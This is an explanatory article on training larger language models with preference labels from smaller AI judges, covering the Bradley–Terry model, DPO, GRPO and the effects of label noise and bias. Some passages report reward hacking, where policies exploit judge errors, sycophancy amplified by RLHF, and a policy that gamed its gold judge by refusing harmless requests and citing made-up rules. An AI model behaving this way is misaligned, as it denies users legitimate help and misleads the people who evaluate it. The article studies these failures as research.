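# Training larger language models on preference labels from smaller AI judges

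## How one model's comparisons train another

To build a large language model, a developer first trains a neural network to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train it on examples of good answers. Most developers add preference training, in which the model learns from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, each with a label marking the better answer. People supplied these labels at first, so the method was named reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When another language model supplies them, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The model being trained is called the policy, and the model that compares or scores its answers is called the judge.

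The judge can have far fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network, and the usual measure of its size) than the policy. Experiments on how much this matters have given seemingly conflicting results, but they used judges in different ways, and that difference matters a good deal. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, had a judge with 125 million parameters label a fixed set of answers, and found that its labels trained policies ten to a hundred times its size about as well as human labels did. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had judges score each new answer the policy wrote, and found that policies learned to exploit every judge that scored answers without reasoning first, even one with 14 billion parameters.

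### One prompt, two answers

A public dataset of human preferences contains two answers to the prompt "What kind of vegetables offer the most health benefits?" One gives kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage as a guess. The other asks whether the user means health benefits or, more specifically, nutrients.

Developers usually get such answers by sampling the policy twice after supervised fine-tuning, though they can also take them from other models or an old dataset. The judge reads the prompt and both answers and picks one. The developer then stores the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ as a preference pair. Training makes the policy more likely to write $y_w$ and less likely to write $y_l$. Over tens of thousands of pairs, this changes the policy's general habits, in this case towards offering an answer or asking what the user meant, depending on which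 the judge preferred.

The human annotator preferred the counter-question, while the small judge that Tao and Li trained preferred the list of vegetables. Neither choice is obviously a mistake, which is a problem for measuring judges by label agreement, the share of pairs on which a judge picks the same answer as a reference labeller. People also disagree with each other fairly often. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that the contractors who labelled data for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

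### Prompted judges and fine-tuned judges

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model given written instructions. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, gave their judge a description of a good summary, a text and two numbered summaries of it. The prompt ended where the judge would write the number of the better summary. They took the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as the next word and rescaled them to sum to one. The resulting label can be 60/40, which carries more information than a bare choice. Prompting the judge to write out its reasoning first usually helped a little.

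Many judges favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, a tendency called position bias. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries, their smallest judge chose the same position both times in 56% of pairs, and their largest did so in 18%. They therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of judges on legal questions, still uses this method.

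A fine-tuned judge is a model trained specifically to judge answers. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) took language models with at most half a billion parameters and replaced the last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then trained the whole network on human preference pairs until the preferred answer tended to get the higher number. This kind of judge, called a reward model, labels a new pair by scoring each answer separately and choosing the one with the higher score.

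Developers can fine-tune a judge or prompt an ordinary model to act as one, and either kind can write out a verdict or give a numerical score, such as one from 1 to 10.

### The mathematics

Scores and comparisons connect through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

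The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the numerical quality of an answer, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between rewards counts. A separate reward model in Tao and Li's study scored the list of vegetables 6.82 and the counter-question 3.25. Read as Bradley–Terry rewards, a gap of 3.57 means a 97% chance that a labeller picks the list. (The actual labeller did not.)

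To fit a reward model, the developer adjusts its parameters to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the stored pairs. The policy then trains against the finished reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard RLHF objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

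Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it answers $x$ with $y$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training prompts and the policy's answers to them. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a copy of the policy frozen before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from that copy and is zero when the two are identical, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference. The penalty matters a lot when the judge is imperfect, because a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the policy near them.

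Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The best policy for the objective above has a known form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

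Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss that needs only the policy, the reference model and the stored pairs. Let $q_w = \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ be the factor by which training has changed the probability of the preferred answer, and $q_l$ the same factor for the rejected answer. Then

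$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta \log q_w - \beta \log q_l)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is now an average over the stored pairs. At the start the policy equals the reference model, both logarithms are zero, and each pair has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.63. Updates push hardest on the pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. The formula treats every label as correct, so a wrong label gets its strongest push exactly when the policy had the ranking right.

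Recent reinforcement learning often uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to one prompt, the judge gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer's advantage $A_i$ is its score relative to the group. In the answer-level form of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training maximizes

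$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]\Big)\right], \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $y_i$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the slightly older policy that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, for a small $\varepsilon$, to limit how far a single update moves the policy. The term "std" is the standard deviation. Scores of 7, 5, 5 and 3 give advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, but so do scores of 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 6.9. Tiny differences in a judge's scores can therefore move the policy as much as real differences in quality.

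### Labelling once or scoring every answer

The judge can label a fixed set of answer pairs once, before the policy trains (offline), or score the policy's new answers throughout training (online). DPO usually runs offline and GRPO online, but the loss doesn't determine which is used. For example, the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an online version of DPO in which the judge compares two new answers from the current policy at every step.

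Early in training, the policy still writes much like the model it started as, so labels on old answers work well enough. Later it writes differently and learns less from those labels, which gives labeling fresh answers a clear advantage. But labeling fresh answers also lets the policy exploit errors in the judge's scoring, because training repeatedly steers it toward answers the judge scores highly.

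Offline and online labeling differ greatly in cost. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, one comparison cost $0.06 from GPT-4 and $0.67 from a human. At six cents each, labeling 100,000 pairs offline costs $6,000, paid once. They point out that a developer who labels offline can afford a large judge. In online training, *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question from a pool of about 144,000 questions, so a single pass over the pool would need some 9.2 million scores. GRPO needs large groups of answers because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an answer's advantage comes entirely from comparison with the other answers to the same question.

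A judge that reasons before scoring takes even more computation. Liu and colleagues ran their policies on four machines with eight graphics processors each, and needed another four machines for the judge. Comparing answers in pairs adds more work, because eight answers need only eight scores but form 28 pairs. Training with a pairwise judge took them about six times as long.

This is why developers use small judges, especially for online training. In *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges for AI agents that operate computers, one full run cost $45 with GPT-5.5 and about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8. Those judges were right on 67% and 70% of the hardest cases, while the best judge costing under $3 was right on 57%. Over the whole test, the cheaper judges scored only about three points lower, so the loss in accuracy is small except on hard cases. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is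 Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise in which a cheap reward model scores most pairs and a strong LLM judge handles only those where the reward model's uncertainty is high.

Another common arrangement uses two judges in sequence. In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, a large model labelled a fixed set of answer pairs, a much smaller reward model learned from those labels, and the reward model scored the policy's answers during training. Descriptions of such runs tend to mention only the large model, although the policy trains against the small one. The reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's answers drift away from the answers it was trained on.

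### Size and skill

In that experiment, the labelling judge, Google's PaLM 2 Large, was larger than the policy, PaLM 2 Extra-Small. Lee and colleagues also ran a version with an Extra-Small judge, the same size as the policy. Tao and Li's judge was smaller than the policies trained on its labels. Good results with a larger judge are weak evidence of how well a smaller one would work, since the larger judge can supply knowledge that the policy lacks.

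Some papers call a judge "small" or "weak" without comparing it to the policy. Here "small" means that the judge has fewer parameters than the policy. A judge with 4 billion parameters is small for Liu and colleagues' 8-billion policy but the same size as their 4-billion one, and their 14-billion judge is larger than all their policies. Small judges predate RLAIF. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of up to 175 billion parameters with a 6-billion reward model that had learned from human labels. They used the smaller reward model partly to save computing and partly because training a 175-billion one could be unstable.

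Parameter count is a poor guide to how well a model judges once some judges have been fine-tuned. Size does help among prompted models of one family. Agreement with human labels rose from 63% for PaLM 2 Extra-Small to 78% for PaLM 2 Large. But Liu and colleagues found that a small fine-tuned judge can outperform a larger prompted one. They measured agreement with a much larger model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning reached 41.7 when only prompted and 87.8 after fine-tuning, while a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter judge that did reason reached 85.9. Some of that gain must come from learning the larger model's preferences, since it also supplied the training labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a similar result with a much smaller gap on public benchmarks, where a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter reward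 model averaged 88.6 and an ensemble of prompted judges averaged 86.0. The ensemble did better where answers were objectively right or wrong.

A high score on a judging benchmark does not guarantee that a model's scores will train a good policy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which beat the paper's prompted judges on a standard benchmark. Policies trained on its scores performed significantly worse in early experiments, and the project went back to a prompted model with 235 billion parameters.

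### Measuring the trained policy

The most direct measure is the human win rate, which is the share of prompts on which people prefer one policy's answer to another's. A rate of 50% means a tie. People tend to like longer answers, so length can raise a policy's win rate. Lee and colleagues' RLAIF policy beat its starting point on 71% of summaries, but on an estimated 59% after they adjusted for length.

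Human ratings are expensive, so most experiments with small judges use a gold reward, the score that a separate reward model gives the policy's answers. Tao and Li report the average score. Afzali and colleagues report how often the trained policy's answer outscores the answer from the same model before preference training. A third measure is the win rate when a model replaces the human raters. Tao and Li had GPT-4 compare policies on 100 prompts, a sample so small that two equally good policies can easily get a win rate of 45% or 55%.

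Gold rewards, like model-judged win rates, are judgments by models. Experimenters often use one strong model as the gold judge and treat its judgments as correct. This lets them detect reward hacking, in which the training judge's score rises while quality as measured by the gold judge falls, but the gold judge can still be wrong. One of Liu and colleagues' policies scored highly with the gold judge by refusing harmless requests and citing made-up rules, and it also did very well on a public benchmark that used a different model as judge.

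The same doubt applies to Afzali and colleagues' finding that a small judge's labels can beat human ones, because a reward model judged the results. It also applies to the vegetable example, where the gold reward agreed with the small judge rather than the human annotator. The annotator may have chosen badly, or the two models may only favor the same kind of answer.

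## What theory predicts when some labels are wrong

Since even a gold judge can be wrong, theory assumes that every answer has a true reward, $r^*(x,y)$, which nobody observes directly. If the true rewards of two answers differ by a margin $m$, a faultless labeller prefers the better one with probability $p = \sigma(m)$, as in the Bradley–Terry model. A faulty judge prefers it with a different probability, $\tilde p$.

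What DPO learns from such a judge is easy to work out if there are enough labels. Let $\hat m$ be the margin the policy has learned between the two answers, which is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. The average loss on the pair is $-\tilde p \log \sigma(\hat m) - (1-\tilde p)\log \sigma(-\hat m)$, and it is lowest when $\sigma(\hat m) = \tilde p$. That gives two formulas:

$$\hat m = \log\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}, \qquad \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{\hat m/\beta}$$

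The policy learns whatever reward margin between two answers would explain the judge's choices. If that margin is $m$, training multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by $e^{m/\beta}$. Fitting a reward model to the same labels and then training the policy against it has the same optimum.

### Random flips

Suppose the judge reverses a fraction $f$ of its labels at random, whatever the pair contains. Then

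$$\tilde p = (1-f)\,p + f\,(1-p) = (1-2f)\,p + f$$

If the true margin is 1, then $p = 0.731$, and with $f = 0.3$ the observed probability is 0.592 and the fitted margin is 0.374. The fitted margin still favors the better answer, as it does for any $f$ below one half, but it is smaller than the true one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the true margin would multiply the odds of the better answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, while the fitted margin multiplies them by about 42. Even so, if the reference model wrote the two answers equally often, the trained policy picks the better one about 98% of the time.

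Small margins shrink to about 40% of their true size, and large ones shrink proportionally more. Even a terrible answer wins 30% of its comparisons because of wrong labels, so no fitted margin can exceed $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. A true margin of 5, for example, is fitted as 0.83. The policy therefore learns which answers are worse, but not how much worse the worst ones are.

All of this assumes that the errors average out. Most datasets label each pair only once, so the errors have to average out across similar pairs, but a large network can memorize the wrong labels instead. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) note in *When Human Preferences Flip* that networks tend to learn general patterns first and fit individual errors later, which is a reason to stop training early.

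In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how wrong labels affect training. They sampled pairs of summaries and chat answers from a 770-million-parameter policy, labelled them with an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model, corrupted a chosen share of the labels and trained the policy with DPO. Below 30% wrong labels, adding ten percentage points of error lowered the trained policy's win rate against the original policy by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained policy still beat the original with 45% of labels wrong, but did worse than the original at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

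The formula gives a curve of roughly this shape. Each additional ten percentage points of flipped labels removes another fifth of a small margin's original size. The first few losses matter little because the remaining margin is still enough to get most comparisons right, but the step from 40% to 50% removes all that is left. Gao and colleagues put the error rate in the preference data developers use at 20% to 40%, which is not far from the steep part of the curve.

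### Errors on close pairs

Random label flips are as likely on a pair of near-equal answers as on a pair in which one answer is plainly bad. A judge's errors are usually less evenly spread. Tao and Li found that their small judge made most of its errors on close pairs.

To see why this matters, let $\Delta_i$ be the true quality gap in pair $i$ and $\eta_i$ the probability that the judge picks the worse answer. If the policy learns to write whichever answer the judge picks, its average loss compared with perfect labels is

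$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \eta_i\,\Delta_i$$

A wrong label causes a loss equal to the gap in quality between the two responses. In a set of 100 pairs, 60 might have a gap of 2 and 40 a gap of 0.1. A judge that errs on 20% of each group has an average loss of 0.248 per pair. A second judge that is always right on the wide gaps and guesses at random on the narrow ones has an average loss of 0.02. Both judges label 80% of the pairs correctly, but the first judge's loss is about twelve times larger.

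Label errors do even less harm if the judge prefers the better answer with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\gamma)$, where a larger $\gamma$ means a more erratic judge. The fitted margin is then exactly $\Delta/\gamma$. Every margin shrinks in the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change, and the developer can undo the whole effect by dividing $\beta$ by $\gamma$.

Gao and colleagues also tested this kind of error, and their result doesn't fit the theory well. At equal error rates, it did about as much harm as random flips. Part of the explanation may be how they reached high error rates. To get 40% wrong labels on the summaries, they had to set $\gamma$ to 3.9. At that setting, the judge mislabels even a pair with a gap of 2 about 37% of the time, so the errors are barely concentrated on close pairs. Their win rate also counts a narrow loss the same as a large one, so it can't show that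 some errors do little harm. They also tried raising $\beta$, which didn't help, but according to the formula it should be lowered.

Tao and Li compared a real judge's errors with random ones. Their small judge disagreed with the human labels on 39.4% of pairs, so they made a second dataset by flipping the human labels on a random 39.4%. A policy trained on the random flips reached a gold reward of 3.91, up from 2.2 before any training. The same policy reached 4.84 when trained on the small judge's labels. This matches the arithmetic, but the comparison favors the judge because some of its disagreements were probably better choices than the human ones, whereas random flips don't tend to be improvements.

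Filtering by confidence also helps with only one of the two kinds of error. Gao and colleagues dropped every pair on which the labeller's confidence was below 0.8. When the errors were concentrated on close pairs, this produced better policies even though it removed over half the data. It didn't help with random flips, which are just as common among confident labels. Gao and colleagues computed confidence from the gold reward model itself, so this is a best case for the idea behind Afzali and colleagues' confidence weights.

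### Consistent bias

A judge that favors bulleted lists makes errors that are all in the same direction. If it adds 0.2 to the reward of any answer with a list, then given two equally good answers, only one of which has a list, it picks the one with the list 55% of the time instead of 50%. This bias would go unnoticed in a label-agreement score.

The effect on the policy is much larger. At $\beta = 0.1$, the bias multiplies the odds of a list by $e^{0.2/0.1} = e^2$, or about 7.4. If a policy trained on correct rewards would use lists in 20% of its answers, one trained with this bias would use them in 65%. More labels from the same judge do not help, because they only give a more precise estimate of the 55% figure, which is itself wrong.

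Even this may be optimistic, because it assumes that the judge's choices vary with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. The small judges in Tao and Li and in Afzali and colleagues always label the higher-scoring answer as better. If two answers were equally good but only one was a list, such a judge with a bias toward lists would pick the list every time, and the fitted margin would be larger than 0.2.

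Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved the general result. Their subject is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, and the biased labellers they have in mind are human, but the mathematics covers any labeller and any habit. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer shows the habit and 0 if it does not. For the optimal policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

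(Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one here.) Training makes the habit more common when the covariance is positive, which happens when answers with the habit make up a larger share of the total exponential weight $e^{r/\beta}$ than of the answers themselves. The result applies to a perfectly optimized policy, so a better training algorithm would not avoid the problem.

For a yes-or-no habit, the change is also proportional to the share of reference answers that have it times the share that don't. A judge therefore can't teach a habit that the reference model never shows, however highly it scores answers with that habit. When the KL penalty is weak, a few extremely high-scoring answers can outweigh the rest, so a habit can spread even though answers with it score lower on average. In the experiments of Shapira and colleagues, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and predicted which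 way the policy drifted. The paper also derives the smallest change to the reward that stops the drift. This change is a penalty on agreement, so a developer has to know which habit to penalize before using it.

A bias like this lowers quality less than the change in habits suggests. With a constant bonus of 0.2, the loss on the true objective (reward minus KL penalty) is at most 0.2 times the rise in the habit's share. In the example, that is 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09, which is small for a policy that now writes lists in most of its answers. This limit no longer holds if the bonus grows with the amount of the feature. If a judge adds 0.2 for every hundred words, each extra hundred words multiplies the odds by another 7.4, and training can keep making answers longer for a long time.

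### Correcting for flips

If the errors really are random, a developer can cancel them. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the DPO loss with

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-f)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - f\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2f}$$

where $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ is the ordinary loss on the pair as labelled and $\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$ is the loss with the label reversed. At $f = 0.3$, each pair counts 1.75 times as labelled and minus 0.75 times the other way round. A correct pair keeps its label with probability $1-f$ and loses it with probability $f$. Averaging the new loss over both outcomes, the reversed terms cancel, and the coefficient on the correct one is $\big((1-f)^2 - f^2\big)/(1-2f)$, which equals 1. On average, then, the policy trains on the clean loss.

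Label smoothing, an older fix, also uses the loss for the reversed label, but adds it where robust DPO subtracts it. This makes training more conservative and moves the policy's margin further from the true one. In the running example, it shrinks the fitted margin a second time, from 0.374 to 0.148.

Robust DPO needs more data because it gives every label more weight, including the wrong ones. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that when a fraction $f$ of the labels is flipped, the error in the policy's parameters grows by a factor of $1/(1-2f)$, and the number of pairs needed for a given quality grows by $1/(1-2f)^2$. Training therefore needs about 6 times as many pairs at 30% flips and 25 times as many at 40%. The cleanest version of the proof covers policies where training adjusts only the last layer, and it assumes that the reference model's answers are varied enough to learn from.

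In the main test of robust DPO, GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, with 40% of the labels reversed at random. Plain DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, label smoothing 0.83, and robust DPO 0.99, the same as plain DPO on clean labels. The test was about as favourable to robust DPO as one could design, because the errors matched the method's assumption exactly, and the experimenters knew the error rate and had removed the close pairs beforehand. The advantage was smaller on a real dataset of human preferences, where robust DPO improved the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by 51%, compared with 46% for plain DPO.

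The method assumes that the flip rate is known and is the same for every pair. With an AI judge, developers don't know the rate, and it varies between pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values on the real dataset and kept the one that did best on held-out pairs. But if the held-out labels come from the same judge as the training labels, they contain the same kinds of errors.

The bigger problem is the assumption that the error rate $f$ is the same for every pair. The corrected loss is lowest at $\sigma(\hat m) = (\tilde p - f)/(1-2f)$. If $f$ is set to 0.3 but the judge makes no extra errors on the earlier pair with a true margin of 1, then $\tilde p$ is 0.731 and the right-hand side is greater than 1. No finite margin satisfies the equation, so the loss keeps falling as the policy increases the margin. The correction also magnifies bias. It treats the 55% preference for lists as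 a stronger preference weakened by label errors, and raises the margin from 0.2 to 0.51. At $\beta = 0.1$, this multiplies the odds of a list by about 160 instead of 7.4.

Making training robust to wrong labels can lower performance even without a bias. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tests a different correction on a task about setting priorities for health workers. On clean labels, plain DPO scored 55 and the robust method scored 35, but with some noise added, plain DPO scored 45 and the robust method 64.

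More recent work by Xu, Ye and colleagues gives each pair its own flip rate, estimated from the lengths of the answers, how predictable they are under the policy, and the gap between the policy's current ratings of them. The method ignores a pair whose estimated rate is 0.5 and reverses the label if the rate is higher. If the estimated rates are right, the method has the same optimum as training on clean labels.

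Their experiments also show that an average flip rate can be badly misleading. They trained a one-billion-parameter policy on a dataset in which the good and bad answers are very different, and reversed labels according to features of the pair. With only 10% of labels reversed, plain DPO's win rate against its starting point fell from 87% to 34%. The policy still ranked 93.5% of clean test pairs correctly, so the usual accuracy check would have missed the problem. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, the same treatment lowered the win rate only from 67% to 60%.

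Gao and colleagues found that low error rates do little harm, but the errors behind these drops are of a different kind. When flips depend on features of the answers, they can be concentrated in one part of the data. An overall rate of 10% may then be close to 100% for pairs of long answers, for example, and the labels no longer preserve the direction there. So $f$ must stay below one half for each kind of pair, not just on average.

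With 20% of labels reversed on the first dataset, robust DPO's win rate was 54% and the new method's was 83%. The new method had an advantage because the simulated flips came from the same sort of formula that it fits, although in these runs it could use only the answers' lengths. Labels alone determine only $\tilde p$, so if a judge prefers lists 55% of the time, the judge could be biased or lists could really be slightly better. No formula can separate these two cases without some trusted labels. The guarantee that the new method learns the right flip rates assumes that the policy already predicts the true preferences. Outside language models, *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that existing methods for removing noise had trouble detecting feature-dependent errors in simulated control tasks.

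### Accurate scores that teach slowly

The results so far concern where training ends up. When the policy trains by reinforcement learning on a judge's scores, the judge also affects how fast training reaches that point, and the judge's accuracy is a poor guide to that speed.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied reward variance, which measures how widely a judge's scores spread over the answers that the policy is likely to write. For two answers $y$ and $y'$ drawn independently from the policy, it equals

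$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks answers, so an accurate model can still give them nearly equal scores, which means the scores have low variance. Reinforcement learning makes above-average answers more likely, so it has little effect when all the likely answers score nearly the same. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

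It follows that a judge can rank every pair correctly and still teach arbitrarily slowly. The reverse also holds. A judge that gets almost every pair wrong can teach quickly, at least for a while, if it scores one good answer far above everything else. (The proof of these two results uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer.)

The experiment used a gold reward model whose scores had been squeezed together without changing their order, which produced a judge with perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. This judge was compared with ordinary reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly but had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. The policy, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, improved significantly faster on the gold reward when it trained on the less accurate judges. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, training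 on one of them even worked better than training on the gold reward itself.

After one pass, improvement in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation comes from only a handful of judges, one of them built to make the point, so it doesn't mean that accuracy does harm. Variance and accuracy together predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy matters more as training goes on, because gold reward levels off sooner with an inaccurate judge and can start to fall.

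The same judge can also give one policy's answers widely varying scores and another's almost equal scores. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies on four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. A reward model with two billion parameters had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest rise in gold reward.

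Random flips in a reward model's training data slow learning through the same mechanism. With 30% of labels flipped, small reward margins shrink to 40% of their size and the reward variance to 16%, which makes the minimum training time about 1.8 times as long. A developer can undo this by rescaling the rewards. GRPO does so automatically when it computes advantages, but this also enlarges the judge's random scoring errors. Offline labelling avoids the problem because each label records only which of two answers was chosen, so there is no spread in rewards to shrink.

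### Predictions for experiments

If labeling errors on pairs of similar quality do little harm, label agreement should only weakly predict the trained policy's quality. Replacing a small judge with a large one should also help little when the large one is better only on those pairs. Experiments that relabel a fixed set of answers can test these predictions, especially if they report how much the answers differ in quality when the judges disagree. Few agreement figures include this information.

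Collecting more labels from the same judge should distinguish random errors from bias. If the errors are random, the policy should approach the one that clean labels produce. If the judge is biased towards a habit, that habit should stay as common as before, and lowering $\beta$ should make it more common. An experimenter who plants a bias of known size $b$ can also check whether the odds of the habit rise by a factor of $e^{b/\beta}$. Agreement on ordinary pairs should hardly change as those odds rise.

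Early progress in reinforcement learning should depend on both the accuracy of a judge's scores and their spread, so judges may rank differently when used with a different policy.

The prediction most relevant to judge size is that a small judge could do as well as a large one offline but much worse online, where it has to label unfamiliar answers. A fixed set of answers from an ordinary model contains few that trigger a judge's worst errors, so those errors have little weight in the average of $\eta_i \Delta_i$. Online training steers the policy towards whatever the judge overrates, so those errors become common, and their gaps can be wide. The difference between the small and large judges would then grow as the policy moves away from the reference model.

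## Experiments that relabel a fixed set of answers

One way to compare judges is to have each label the same prompts and answers, train a copy of the policy on each set of labels, and see which copy turns out best. This comparison is cleaner than most because only the labels differ. Among experiments of this kind, Tao and Li's provides the strongest support for small judges.

### A judge with 125 million parameters

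Tao and Li used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers compared pairs of chat answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Filtering by length left 100,000 training pairs. They trained the judge, OPT-125M, the smallest model in Meta's open OPT family, on the human labels for half of these pairs. They then hid the human labels on the other half and had the judge label those pairs, so the judge replaced 50,000 human labels but needed another 50,000 for its training. They trained one copy of the policy on the judge's labels and another on the human labels for the same pairs.

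Tao and Li trained the judge with DPO and scored each answer by how much that training had raised its probability, which is the DPO reward formula without the constant. (An ordinary reward model worked equally well, with a final gold reward of 4.86 against 4.84.) The policy went through supervised fine-tuning on the answers the judge preferred, then DPO on the judge's pairs. They repeated the whole procedure on a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. The gold rewards were:

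| Policy | Chat, judge's labels | Chat, human labels | Summaries, judge's labels | Summaries, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 | 3.29 | 2.71 |
| OPT 2.7B | 5.59 | 5.39 | 3.76 | 3.45 |
| OPT 6.7B | 6.65 | 6.19 | 4.03 | 3.83 |
| OPT 13B | 6.91 | 6.69 | 4.42 | 4.17 |
| Gemma 7B | 7.49 | 7.28 | | |
| Mistral 7B | 7.90 | 7.19 | | |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.52 | 8.20 | | |

The judge's labels did better in all eleven comparisons. Two other gold reward models gave mostly the same result. When GPT-4 compared the chat policies, the win rates were close to 50%.

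Tao and Li tested the effect of judge size by keeping the 1.3-billion-parameter policy and changing the judge. Fine-tuned judges with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters led to gold rewards of 4.84, 4.78 and 4.91, while a prompted GPT-4 led to 4.52. They concluded that the judge's size matters little.

Only the 125-million-parameter judge was smaller than this policy. GPT-4 differed from the other judges in training as well as size, since it had not trained on the human labels for this dataset. Its low score is therefore better evidence for fine-tuning a judge than for using a small one, and Tao and Li interpret it similarly.

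### Differences too small to measure

The main results come from one random split of the data. Tao and Li repeated the comparison between the judge and humans on five more splits. The judge's labels averaged 4.81 and the human labels 4.67, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. A variance of 0.12 is a standard deviation of about 0.35, so a single run can easily differ from the average by a third of a point. The four judges of different sizes differed by at most 0.39, which is close to that standard deviation.

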